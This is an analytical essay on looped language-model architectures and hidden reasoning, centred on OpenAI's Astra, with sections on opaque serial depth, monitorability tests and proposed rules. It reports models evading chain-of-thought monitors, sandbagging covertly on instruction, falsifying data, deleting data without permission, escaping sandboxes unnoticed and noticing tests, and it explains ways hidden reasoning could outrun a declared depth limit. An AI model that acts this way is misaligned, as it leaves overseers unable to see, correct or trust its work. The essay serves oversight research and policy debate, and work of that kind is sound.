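Earlier studies had found that a developer with a fixed amount of computing power gets better results by adding parameters to a model than by adding loops. Gao and colleagues presented their model Loopie, released in July 2026, as a way to overcome that limit. Loopie has 20 billion parameters, uses about 2 billion of them for each token, and loops twice. Its advantage seems to be that it runs about 30% faster than an ordinary model doing the same amount of calculation, because it uses memory more efficiently.

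Developers can add looping to a model that has already been trained. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence* (McLeish et al., 2025) converted ordinary models into looped ones and gradually increased the number of loops during further training. The converted models did better at maths than the originals did with the same amount of extra computing. Nanbeige's developers got better results by looping from the start than by converting a model later. The two findings don't conflict, because Nanbeige's developers compared two kinds of looped model, while McLeish et al. compared looped models with ordinary ones. A ban that covered only a model's initial design would miss these conversions.

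Kahn mentions another private benefit, which is that reasoning a model never writes down is harder to copy. American developers accuse Chinese ones of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, including its written reasoning. This benefit is probably small for OpenAI, which has hidden most of its models' reasoning from users since its first reasoning model. Pachocki says it did so partly to prevent distillation.

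In the earlier two-company example, these measurements imply a smaller gain for a developer that loops alone and a smaller gain left over once everyone loops. If looping saves closer to 10% of computing than 90%, developers and their customers would lose much less from a ban than the coverage implied, and developers would have less reason to break it. This would change if looping worked much better at the frontier than in published research. OpenAI may know whether it does, but it has published no such comparison.

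### From the first report to the release

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in a post now titled *Path to Astra* that its unreleased model, Astra, had reached the company's highest category of cybersecurity risk. The same day, The Information, citing an anonymous source, reported that Astra used looping.

The article was more cautious than many reactions to it. In a passage that *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes, it said the loss of visible reasoning "isn't necessarily a significant issue with Astra", but warned that developers might "adopt and supercharge" the technique. The article also compared Astra's method with Huginn's and pointed out that Korbak and colleagues had cited the Huginn study in their 2025 paper, which several OpenAI researchers, including Pachocki, had signed.

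Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim reports. His colleague Buck Shlegeris was "extremely concerned" that OpenAI would now be able to increase the recurrence massively. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who runs the standards organisation Guidelight, said OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few "redlines", but hoped the report was mistaken.

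Adler's red line was a taboo among safety researchers that no company had formally accepted. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers only to weigh monitorability, not to rule out looping. A developer that measured looping's effect on monitorability and judged it small could claim to have followed their advice.

Pachocki replied about four hours after the article appeared. He wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". The one technical fact he gave was that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth means the number of sequential steps a model can take between tokens. GPT-4 was released in 2023, before models that reason at length in writing.

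OpenAI has never published the number of layers in GPT-4. If it had 100, Astra could make up to 200 layer passes per token, either by running 50 layers four times or by running 200 separate layers without loops. Pachocki's statement therefore implies a limit on how much hidden work Astra can do between tokens, but it doesn't show whether Astra loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a guess of three or four loops, assuming that a single pass through Astra's layers is somewhat shallower than one through GPT-4's.

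The reply reassured some of the critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, had called the report "very bad if true" and now welcomed what looked like a minor change. Tomek Korbak, lead author on the 2025 paper, had since joined OpenAI. He said it would be one of the darkest days in AI when a leading developer trained a "frontier-scale recurrent" language model, and that "this day is not today". He probably meant a model that carries a hidden state across a task, or one that loops far more than Astra. If he meant any looping, he was contradicting The Information. Much of the alarm came from people using one word for designs with very different depths.

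OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Greenblatt wrote that day that it seemed able to solve hard competition maths problems "entirely in its head", according to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026). That is a good reason to worry about hidden reasoning in general, but it doesn't show that looping is responsible, because ordinary models also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning as they get bigger and their training improves.

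### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI said little about Astra's design when it released the model. In its safety overview, the company acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, but doesn't mention looping. The section on training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data and reinforcement learning but not the arrangement of the layers. When Hashim asked for more detail, the company referred him back to Pachocki's post. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* noted that Pachocki had called the reporting confused without denying that Astra used looping.

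The main claims about Astra's design therefore rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Who made it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Astra loops some of its layers | An anonymous source, through The Information | Likely; Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied it |
| OpenAI limited looping to keep the reasoning readable | The Information and Kahn | Reported; Pachocki's quoted words give only a limit on depth |
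| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki | On the record, but outsiders can't check it |
| Astra loops three or four times | A post on LessWrong | A guess based on Pachocki's figure |
| Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Confirmed by OpenAI's own tests |
| Changes of architecture did not cause that decline | Korbak, for OpenAI | Disputed |

Pachocki addressed the last of these claims on 6 September in the essay *An Alien Mind*. The essay gives three reasons why reading the chain of thought is becoming less reliable, and looping is not one of them. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise. Models are also getting better at controlling how they reason, and better pretraining makes them more capable without any written reasoning.

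*Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that this is the whole explanation. It argues that monitorability fell further than the trend in capabilities would predict, and suggests looping, other training changes or accidental pressure on the chain of thought as possible causes. The gap is a reason to investigate, but outsiders can't identify the cause from it because they don't know what else OpenAI changed. OpenAI could settle much of the question by training two models that differ only in looping and publishing how well a monitor reads each. The company's own November study gives the critics some support, since it included architecture among the causes.

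OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that same month. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the seven main safety findings in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). One is that Astra is better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. None of the seven concerns the model's architecture.

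More looping could produce both changes, but so could better training. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it often needs fewer words. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna is smaller than GPT-5.6 Sol and writes about 80% more tokens to get similar results, but nobody took this difference as a sign that Sol was hiding its reasoning. The length of a model's written reasoning is therefore weak evidence of whether its developer has added loops.

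### A setting that developers can turn up

Defenders of looping say it has much the same effect as adding layers, which developers have done for years without protest. A 32-layer model that runs its layers twice makes 64 layer passes, as many as an ordinary 64-layer model. *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces an exchange in which a researcher who posts as xuan made this argument and promised to reconsider if Astra turned out to do something like 100 passes' worth of work before each token.

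A looped model might be easier to inspect than an ordinary one of the same depth. Ouro is trained to be able to stop after any loop, so a developer can convert its internal state after each loop into a predicted token. In an informal test, the prediction stayed the same through every loop for more than 95% of tokens. A monitor could focus on the few that changed. But the predictions wouldn't show why they changed, and a series of single tokens reveals much less than a written argument.

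The comparison with extra layers holds for a model with a fixed number of loops, but that number is easy to change. To double the depth of an ordinary model, a developer has to add layers and train them, and every later step of training costs more. A developer could train a looped model mostly with few loops and then run it with more. The Huginn study showed that this can work, since its model rarely ran 64 loops in training but could use them afterwards. Greenblatt mainly feared that the number of loops would gradually increase until the model did nearly all its reasoning internally. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, speaking personally, took a similar position. He was "not too worried" about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but thought a slide towards large numbers of loops would be very bad.

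Whether developers increase the number of loops depends on how much they gain from it. Greenblatt conceded that the news would be "a lot less concerning" if Astra used only a few loops and would gain little from more. Most of the published evidence suggests that models gain little from more than a few loops. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two because a third brought only a small improvement and made training slower and less stable. Fu and colleagues (2026) found that a small looped model of the usual kind got worse between three and six loops and failed completely at nine. Their more stable version reached 12, but became unpredictable when it ran more loops than it had been trained with. The larger models in the literature have also used fewer loops, from an average of 32 in Huginn to four in Ouro and two in Loopie.

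Running the looped layers eight times takes eight times as much arithmetic in those layers as running them once, and it fills the model's cache eight times as fast. Writing eight tokens of notes takes similar resources and leaves text that a monitor can read.

But these limits may not last. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 can carry at most about 18 bits, while the internal state that a loop passes on contains thousands of numbers. If researchers learn to train deep loops reliably, a model could carry far more of its work from one step to the next than it can by writing text. All the published looped models are also much smaller than Astra. The evidence is a fair reason to doubt that developers will soon run hundreds of loops, but it is too weak to support predictions several years ahead.

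A developer that went much further might find it very hard to return to written reasoning. The researcher Alex Mallen argued that models able to reason privately for long periods would probably develop concepts that people don't understand, and might pass messages to each other in the same form. If Mallen is right, a limit on loops would be much easier to adopt while models still depend on written reasoning.

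### Whether rivals will copy it

Several experts Kahn interviewed worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. If OpenAI's best model loops, competitors may feel free to loop theirs, and one of them may care less about monitoring. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI did not.

Looping was already public before anyone reported on Astra. Huginn's makers published their paper and model in early 2025, and ByteDance and Nanbeige's developers had also released looped models. In September, rivals learned that a leading developer apparently thought looping good enough for its most important product. That could encourage companies that had seen the research but doubted that looping would work in a very large model.

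Joshua Achiam of OpenAI would neither confirm nor deny the article's accuracy, but objected that publishing the technical methods behind frontier models speeds their spread, and that only an extraordinary public interest could justify doing so. He has a point, though it is weaker for a method that was already in the literature. His point also raises a difficulty for anyone who wants a ban, because safety researchers couldn't have objected to looping in Astra without the leak, but the leak also drew competitors' attention to it. Confidential reports to an inspector would avoid some of that problem.

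Nanda's remarks were one employee's opinion and did not commit Google to anything. Google and Anthropic don't publish the layer counts of their leading models, so a promise from either company to use no loops, or only a few, would be as hard to check as Pachocki's statement about Astra. The Chinese models Ouro and Nanbeige are much easier to check, because anyone can download them and read in the accompanying files how many times the layers run. If their makers joined a ban, outsiders could check every model released with such files, but not the models the makers didn't release.

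## Judging the danger of hidden reasoning before it has caused harm

Nobody has shown that hidden reasoning has caused a serious accident, so the case for limiting it rests on indirect evidence. Researchers can calculate how much reasoning a model's design would let it hide, measure what the model can do without writing out its reasoning, or watch how it behaves under a monitor. Any of these methods can mislead, because a model with little room for hidden reasoning may still have enough to do harm, a model with plenty may never misuse it, and a model may behave well only because it recognises a test.

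### Counting the steps a model can hide

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the longest run of simple operations, each needing the result of the one before, that a model can carry out without producing readable text. A simple operation, such as an addition, acts on one or two numbers, and operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. The paper counts operations rather than the more obvious measure, the number of layers a model runs before it writes something, because engineers disagree about what counts as a layer.

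The smallest example is a network that takes in one number, passes it through two layers of four units each, and puts out one number. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight (one step) and replaces a negative result with zero (one step). Each unit in the second layer multiplies four inputs at once (one step), adds the results in pairs (two steps), and replaces a negative total with zero (one step). The output takes one step to multiply and two to add. The depth is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

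If the network ran its second layer twice, the depth would be 2 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 13. If it ran that layer ten times, the depth would be 45, although the network would still store only 24 weights.

For Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, the same method gives a depth of 4,490 for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. These are upper limits, because there may be a shorter way to do the same calculation.

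The result depends heavily on what counts as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that partly to expert judgement. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter rule for Redwood Research. Text counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as prose or computer code. The developer must not have added new symbols without human meanings, or trained the model to use words as a code for its internal numbers. For an ordinary transformer, their version of the depth is roughly

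L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token, S is the length of the text in tokens, and both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a d of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Running all the layers twice gives 10,320, and running them four times gives 20,640. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. If the model instead passed its hidden state from token to token for 1,000 tokens, the depth would be about 5 million.

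Anyone who knows the design can calculate this number before training starts, when the design is still easy to change. But the number doesn't reflect most of what happens later. A model's depth would stay the same even if reinforcement learning turned its notes into gibberish. The measure can also raise false alarms. Sheffield and colleagues say DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, scores high only because it performs long chains of operations that each take very little compute, and they call this a flaw in their definition.

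### Why a declared limit may not protect anyone

The safety researcher Fabien Roger proposed treating a model as relying mainly on text if it does fewer than 100,000 operations in a row without writing. Geoffrey Irving, also a safety researcher, objects that a limit on consecutive operations helps only if it is very low. By Roger's count, GPT-3, a model from 2020, does about 400 per token, so it could have looped about 250 times without writing and still met the standard. A model that can make a harmful plan in a few hundred layers' worth of work would pass easily.

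How depth is counted also matters. Redwood's formula gives GPT-3 a depth of about 8,000, twenty times Roger's figure, so a limit of "10,000 steps" could be strict or almost meaningless depending on which formula is used. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret designs report their depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's. Pachocki's comparison of Astra with GPT-4 doesn't meet this standard, because GPT-4's design is also secret.

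A developer could even truthfully declare a low limit and still build a model that does long chains of hidden reasoning. A looped model normally stores separate internal results for each pass through its layers, and the first pass on a new token reads only what first passes stored for earlier tokens. Huginn's developers also described a version that reuses the storage to save memory. Suppose a model makes ten passes per token but keeps only five sets of results for each token, so that the sixth pass overwrites what the first one stored. The first pass on the next token then reads the sixth pass's results from the previous token. Each token can extend the hidden reasoning by another five passes, so after 1,000 tokens the chain could be about 5,000 passes long.

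Sheffield and colleagues accept this argument and say depth would then grow with the length of the text. No public evidence shows that Astra shares its storage this way, and Nanbeige's developers found that sharing made their model worse. But OpenAI hasn't said how Astra's storage works, or whether Pachocki's figure covers one token or a whole response. A limit on depth needs to cover the whole response.

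A model that must write out its reasoning to reach an answer may still leave out what a monitor needs. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, a 2026 study of four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, found monitoring failures in such cases. Low depth therefore limits silent reasoning but does not guarantee that the written reasoning is informative.

### What models can do without writing

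Tests of ability avoid some of these problems because they don't require knowledge of a model's design. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gives models competition maths problems and prevents them from writing any working. It rates each problem by how long a strong student would need, and estimates the problem length at which a model succeeds half the time. In the system card for Astra, this length was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By December AISI put Astra at about 40 minutes and the best earlier model at about 6, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

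Such a large jump is hard to dismiss, but AISI warned that the September figure might be too high because Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. The test also covers only maths. OpenAI found a similar increase in its own tests, including on tasks where the model had to give a number immediately and so couldn't work through the problem in its answer.

In *Think Fast* (2026), Gould and colleagues estimated that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the layers would make the length about six times as long, and the rise from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes would take about 2.3 times as many layers. This fits a guess by Sheffield and colleagues that Astra may have two or three times as many layers as OpenAI's earlier models.

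The fit may be a coincidence. The researchers aren't very confident in their exact estimate, because their comparison of open models had several confounders. Models with more layers also tend to be larger and better trained, which could explain much of the improvement. Running the same layers again would probably help less than adding new ones.

An informal test suggests that depth is not the main cause of Astra's lead over GPT-4. Models had to follow long chains of simple sums without writing intermediate results. Astra managed chains about seven times as long as GPT-4 could, although Pachocki says it is at most twice as deep. Astra sometimes used statistical shortcuts to guess the result, but it still led the other models by a factor of about three when the tester removed the most obvious shortcuts. Unless Astra shares its stored results between passes, most of its lead probably comes from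 using its layers better.

Being good at silent maths also doesn't make a model equally good at deception. Joey Yudelson roughly estimated that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test of secret sabotage, whereas 1.3 times as many may double its ability at maths.

### How Astra behaved under a monitor

Behaviour is the closest of the three to what people fear. The basic tests in Astra's system card come from a suite that OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced in December 2025. Another AI model, the monitor, looks at part of the record and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a planted hint changed its answer, which steps it used to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a programming task. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share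 of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

A monitor that read only the notes generally did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter notes, which were sometimes empty. The gap narrowed when both models wrote at length, but it remained in two of the tests. In one, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers to health questions, but its notes gave a reason that appeared independent of that opinion. A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra than on its predecessor, but one that saw both notes and actions generally did worse.

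Other tests measured what Astra could do on request:

| Measurement | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about the form or content of its notes (OpenAI, notes of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 60.9% | 16.1% |
| Followed such instructions in AISI's test | 93% | 48% |
| Monitor of the notes caught deliberate wrong answers when the model had orders to hide them | Below 11% | Nearly 100% |
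| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 34 cases | 73 cases |

The first two rows measure controllability, or how well a model can shape its reasoning when asked. OpenAI's version pairs ordinary exam questions with instructions such as avoiding certain words in the reasoning. Controllability is only an indirect sign of danger. *The First Few Tokens Matter*, a 2026 study of this ability, calls it an open question whether greater control leads to lower monitorability. It cites research in which some kinds of control predicted later concealment, but control over letter case did not.

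The third row is more worrying because it measures concealment itself. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". But Astra underperformed covertly in the tests because testers told it to. Astra also showed a small sign of evading monitoring without being told to. When testers instructed it to attack a decoy system and merely mentioned that a monitor was reading its notes, it wrote less and the monitor caught fewer attacks. A monitor that could also see its actions caught all the attacks.

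Astra couldn't hide long reasoning when OpenAI asked it to solve maths problems secretly during a programming job. OpenAI chose problems that normally took Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, and a monitor with access to everything always detected the maths. This supports the structural argument that sufficiently long reasoning still has to pass through text.

The last row of the table is OpenAI's main evidence that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, but the company's own monitor counted the cases. If Astra is harder to monitor, some of the fall could be due to misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Missed cases probably don't explain the whole fall, because many of the serious ones, such as deleting data without permission, are visible in the model's actions. Astra's notes also mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI left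 out the tasks where either model's notes mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases.

Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In one test, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because its time was short and the model often mentioned that it might be in a test.

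### What AISI found across developers

In December AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and a technical report, with results for models from more than one company. It found that recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, but still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not report how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

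AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a model can reach. The monitor had access to the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 of every 100 runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

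The sandbox result shows that reading a model's actions alone is an unreliable substitute for reading its notes. It doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 hid its reasoning, because the monitor never looked at that reasoning. It is also a weak warning about one architecture, since AISI's results concern models from different developers and don't isolate the effect of any design.

### Whether monitorability would fall anyway

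The strongest challenge to an architecture ban comes from OpenAI's November 2026 study, in which Wang and colleagues found that models' ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Developers will keep making those improvements whether or not they use loops.

Later training can also make models harder to monitor. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, a 2026 study, trained models to reason in the voice of a chosen character. The models then revealed less about what they were doing, although nobody had trained them to conceal anything. Tasks that needed a lot of reasoning remained easier to monitor.

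Training models to write shorter reasoning notes is less clearly harmful. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, a 2026 comparison of several methods, found that monitorability mostly survived. Where it fell, the size of the drop depended on how much shorter the notes were.

OpenAI said in the system card that it was "quite confident" architecture was not specifically the cause of Astra's greater control over its notes. That statement covers only controllability, not the other properties that make a model hard to monitor. An ability can also correlate closely with pretraining and still improve further with extra depth.

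Better pretraining helps a model use the steps it has, while the architecture limits how many it has. Pretraining can make an ordinary transformer with a depth of 5,000 much better at silent reasoning, but the model still can't carry out a silent chain of 5 million dependent steps. Wang and colleagues' finding therefore weakens the case for banning two or three loops much more than the case for banning designs that carry hidden states across a whole task.

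A ban on modest looping might still give developers more time. If better pretraining doubled the length of silent reasoning every year, banning a technique that doubles it once would delay any given length by a year. *Astra is hard to monitor* finds no promising backup plan at OpenAI and predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to do its present job. If that is right, a delay would be valuable, but a ban couldn't preserve monitoring for long.

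### Who should have to prove what

Critics of a technique can rarely prove that it will cause harm, and developers can't prove that it won't. Requiring critics to show that harm is likely would let developers adopt almost anything new, but requiring developers to rule out harm completely would amount to a ban. It makes more sense to base the standard of proof on how bad it would be to wrongly allow the technique or wrongly ban it.

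Suppose a ban on looping would cost developers and customers $1 billion in lost savings, and looping, if dangerous, would do $50 billion of damage. A fully effective ban is worth having if the chance that looping is dangerous exceeds 2%. A court that required critics to show that danger was more likely than not would reject many worthwhile bans.

Reassuring test results may not change the decision. Suppose there is a 10% chance that looping is dangerous, and that the available tests would detect the danger 60% of the time and never flag a safe design. If a looped model passes, the chance of danger falls to 0.04/0.94, or about 4%, which is still twice the 2% threshold. But if monitorability is falling for other reasons and a ban would prevent only half the damage, the threshold rises to 4% and the decision is close. The case for a ban therefore depends on how good the tests are and how much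 of the decline a ban would stop.

A false alarm is usually easier to correct than a missed danger. Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments over a conjectured risk, tested it, and relaxed the rules within a few years. Looping seems similar, since the published savings are modest and developers could adopt it later if it proved safe. A mistaken ban could do much more harm if the technique greatly improved medicine or defences against other AI. Repeated false alarms could also make developers and governments ignore a warning about a real danger.

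Missing a real danger could be the worse mistake, because companies would have built products, chips and training methods around the technique by the time anyone noticed. Some damage may be repairable. Anwar and colleagues found that, on three benchmarks, their training method also made undamaged models' behaviour easier to predict from the models' notes. But training a model to write more informative notes doesn't remove its ability to reason without them.

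Developers should have to produce most of the evidence, because outsiders can't. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, a 2026 study of whether more loops reduce monitorability, had to rely on Ouro, which is far smaller than Astra. The study identified no other open model family that reasoned well enough and let researchers vary the number of loops.

Developers' published results are hard to compare. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all report how much reading a model's written reasoning helps a monitor, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 proposal for common reporting, points out that they use different tasks, conditions and measures. A developer that chooses its own test can also choose one its model passes. Critics should say in advance which results would satisfy them, since otherwise a developer could meet every demand and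 still face the same objection.

OpenAI has accepted part of this burden, saying it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models' good behaviour extends to new situations. It hasn't said what the limit is, so nobody outside the company can tell when a model has crossed it.

### Harm that takes several generations to appear

Reassuring evidence can go out of date quickly. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models struggled to control their reasoning even when they knew they were being monitored, and it judged this ability "unlikely to currently pose a major risk". It also found that control decreased with further training after pretraining. Astra, released six months later, had far more control, which increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's judgment was reasonable for the models it had tested, but would have been a poor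 basis for permitting a technique in later ones.

AISI had a similar experience with its own forecast. Its May report, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might degrade. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

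A developer that compares each model only with the last one may never see a drop in detection large enough to stop a release, even if the total decline is large. For example, if a monitor catches 95% of misbehaviour and loses a tenth of its remaining detection rate with each new model, it catches about 62% after four generations. Comparing every model with the same early one would reveal the total loss, as long as the tests stayed difficult enough and were kept out of the training data.

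The model that causes harm may not itself use the suspect technique. Wang and colleagues found that models can gain more control over their reasoning from another model's notes. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that an ordinary transformer could similarly learn dangerous skills from the output of a much deeper model, and they want companies to disclose when they train a model this way. Without that disclosure, investigators could see that a harmful model has an ordinary design and wrongly conclude that the technique played no part.

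## Competing rules for hidden reasoning

Safety researchers who agree that hidden reasoning is dangerous still disagree about what developers should promise. An outcome rule allows any method if the finished model passes a stated test. An architecture rule forbids a way of building or training a model. A disclosure rule forbids no method but requires developers to report their methods and test results.

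| | Outcome rule | Architecture rule | Disclosure rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it forbids** | Using a model that can carry out sabotage unseen | Designs that allow long hidden reasoning | Keeping the design or the test results secret |
| **Who decides** | Testers, once the model exists | Whoever drafts the rule, before training starts | Nobody in advance; customers and governments react to the reports |
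| **Main cost** | Testing, and sometimes a finished model that nobody may use | The savings from the forbidden design | Some trade secrets |
| **How to check it** | Repeat the tests on the finished model | Inspect the model's code and training | Compare the report with the code |

### Testing the finished model

In 2026 the safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed an outcome rule for the models that AI companies use internally. A company could use a model only if testers doing their best could not get it to carry out serious sabotage unnoticed. In each test, as in SHADE-Arena, the model would have an ordinary task and a secret harmful one. A monitor about as capable as the model would watch for anything suspicious, with the same tools the company uses in practice, including any that read the model's internal state.

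The tests would measure how well a model can carry out sabotage when pushed to do it, so its good behaviour at other times would not affect the result. A model might still pass by deliberately failing at the sabotage, which is one reason for testers to train it on the task instead of just asking it to try.

Hubinger thinks hidden reasoning and penalties on the chain of thought are dangerous almost entirely because they help a model hide sabotage, so he leaves the choice of method open. Companies' risk reports rely heavily on the claim that current models can't carry out serious sabotage without revealing it in their chain of thought. Defenders of the techniques mostly answer that monitoring won't suffer, because they expect developers to learn to read internal states or supervised chains of thought to become more complete. If they are right, models that use the techniques will pass the test.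 A company whose model fails can improve its monitor or undo whatever made the model harder to read. The rule would also catch a decline in readability caused by better pretraining, which a ban on looping would miss.

Hubinger thinks the hardest part is deciding how much to push the model. Testers could begin by training it to complete the sabotage without alerting the monitor, and he expects current models to fail even with that training. In the long run, this test would probably be too harsh, so he would match the pressure in the test to the pressure in real training. For example, a developer that scored the chain of thought during real training would have to score it to a similar extent in the test.

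The proposal sets no pass mark, and testers can easily miss a low failure rate. If a model could complete one sabotage task in 100 unnoticed, testers who ran 100 tasks would see no failures 37% of the time. They would need about 300 tasks to reduce that to 5%.

One researcher welcomed the rule as a limit on capability. Larger models do more reasoning without writing it down, so developers would eventually have to improve their monitors before they could use a larger model. Another doubted the premise that models can't yet evade monitoring, because the monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic had already failed in several serious incidents.

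### Deciding before training

The most detailed reply to Hubinger argued for an architecture rule. Its author thought the outcome rule was better than no commitment, but expected companies to decide badly once they had a finished model they were eager to use.

Giving up looping costs a developer much less before training than after. *SMELT* estimates that a developer that rules out looping before a $100 million training run gives up $7 million to $18 million. If it learns afterwards that the looped model fails the test, starting again without loops costs another $100 million and delays the product. Hubinger's critic expects companies to look for something cheaper, such as a little extra training to repair the model's notes, and then to argue that the repaired model passes. Experiments by Anwar and colleagues suggest that this training would only partially repair the notes.

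Tests also cover only misbehaviour that somebody has thought of. Someone reading a chain of thought may find a plan or motive that no test was designed to detect. A model could pass every sabotage test and still be much harder to understand when something unexpected happens. Some researchers fear that hidden reasoning makes a model more likely to develop secret aims, which Hubinger's test wouldn't measure.

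Hubinger answered that clear evidence of harm makes a technique easier to stop. Safety staff who can show that a new design has damaged monitoring have a good chance of getting it removed from the next model. Without such evidence, they must ask colleagues to give up a promising idea on suspicion. The history of penalising written reasoning supports Hubinger's view, since experiments gave developers a good reason to avoid the penalty, although developers also lost very little by avoiding it.

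The critic agreed that evidence would help, but doubted that it would arrive in time. The first model with a new design might be no better at silent reasoning, but later models might improve faster. Suppose that models with the old and the new design can both solve four-minute problems without writing. If that time grows by half with each generation under the old design and doubles under the new one, the models reach six and eight minutes after one generation, and a rough test might miss the difference. After four generations they reach about 20 and 64 minutes. By then the developer may have built its chips, software and training methods around the new design. The critic concluded that the best time to argue for a limit is before companies have invested heavily, while political interest is high.

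Hubinger's answer works for a technique that does obvious damage immediately. If the damage builds up slowly, a limit set in advance is safer. Developers would also give up fairly little by limiting looping, because the published savings are small. They could also adopt both rules, as the critic suggested. An architecture rule would remove one source of pressure on the tests, and the tests would catch declines unrelated to architecture.

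Another participant in the discussion suggested that an architecture rule might ban designs in which the chain of hidden steps can grow without limit as the model works. People use the word "neuralese" both for these designs and for notes that drift into text nobody can follow. The participant thought the designs less likely to cause trouble than the notes, with a chance of perhaps 25%, but potentially much more dangerous. The designs also have a precise mathematical definition, so a ban on them is easier to write. It would still allow a model like Nanbeige, which runs its layers twice for each token.

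### Reporting how much a model can hide

Redwood Research wants AI companies to publish how much hidden reasoning and hidden communication their designs allow. The main figure would be a model's opaque serial depth. Redwood says publicly available AI models can already estimate it well from a description of the design.

A looped model can run at different depths, so Redwood cares most about the greatest depth a company uses in practice. It also considers it useful to know the usual range and how deep the model could readily run while still working well.

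The figure can also cover groups of agents. A message in ordinary text ends the hidden chain, but if agents exchange internal states, the chain continues from one agent to the next. Suppose four agents work one after another, and each takes 40 hidden steps with a network whose depth is 5,160. The total depth is 4 × 40 × 5,160, or 825,600, compared with 5,160 if they write everything down.

Redwood admits that the measure would miss one worrying change. If models can already reason silently for a long time, letting them exchange internal states may barely lengthen the longest chain, but it would remove messages that a monitor could have read. Redwood also thinks depth should supplement tests of monitorability, not replace them.

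Disclosure might reveal less about a company's methods than it seems. A depth of 18,000 could come from 200 ordinary layers or from 50 layers that run four times, so the number alone doesn't show whether a model loops. This partly answers Joshua Achiam's objection that publishing technical methods speeds their spread, although rivals would still learn that a successful model was unusually deep.

A company that publishes its depth while its rivals keep theirs secret invites criticism that the rivals avoid. That is a good reason for an industry standard, which Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has called for. A standard would also stop companies from choosing the most reassuring-sounding description of their design.

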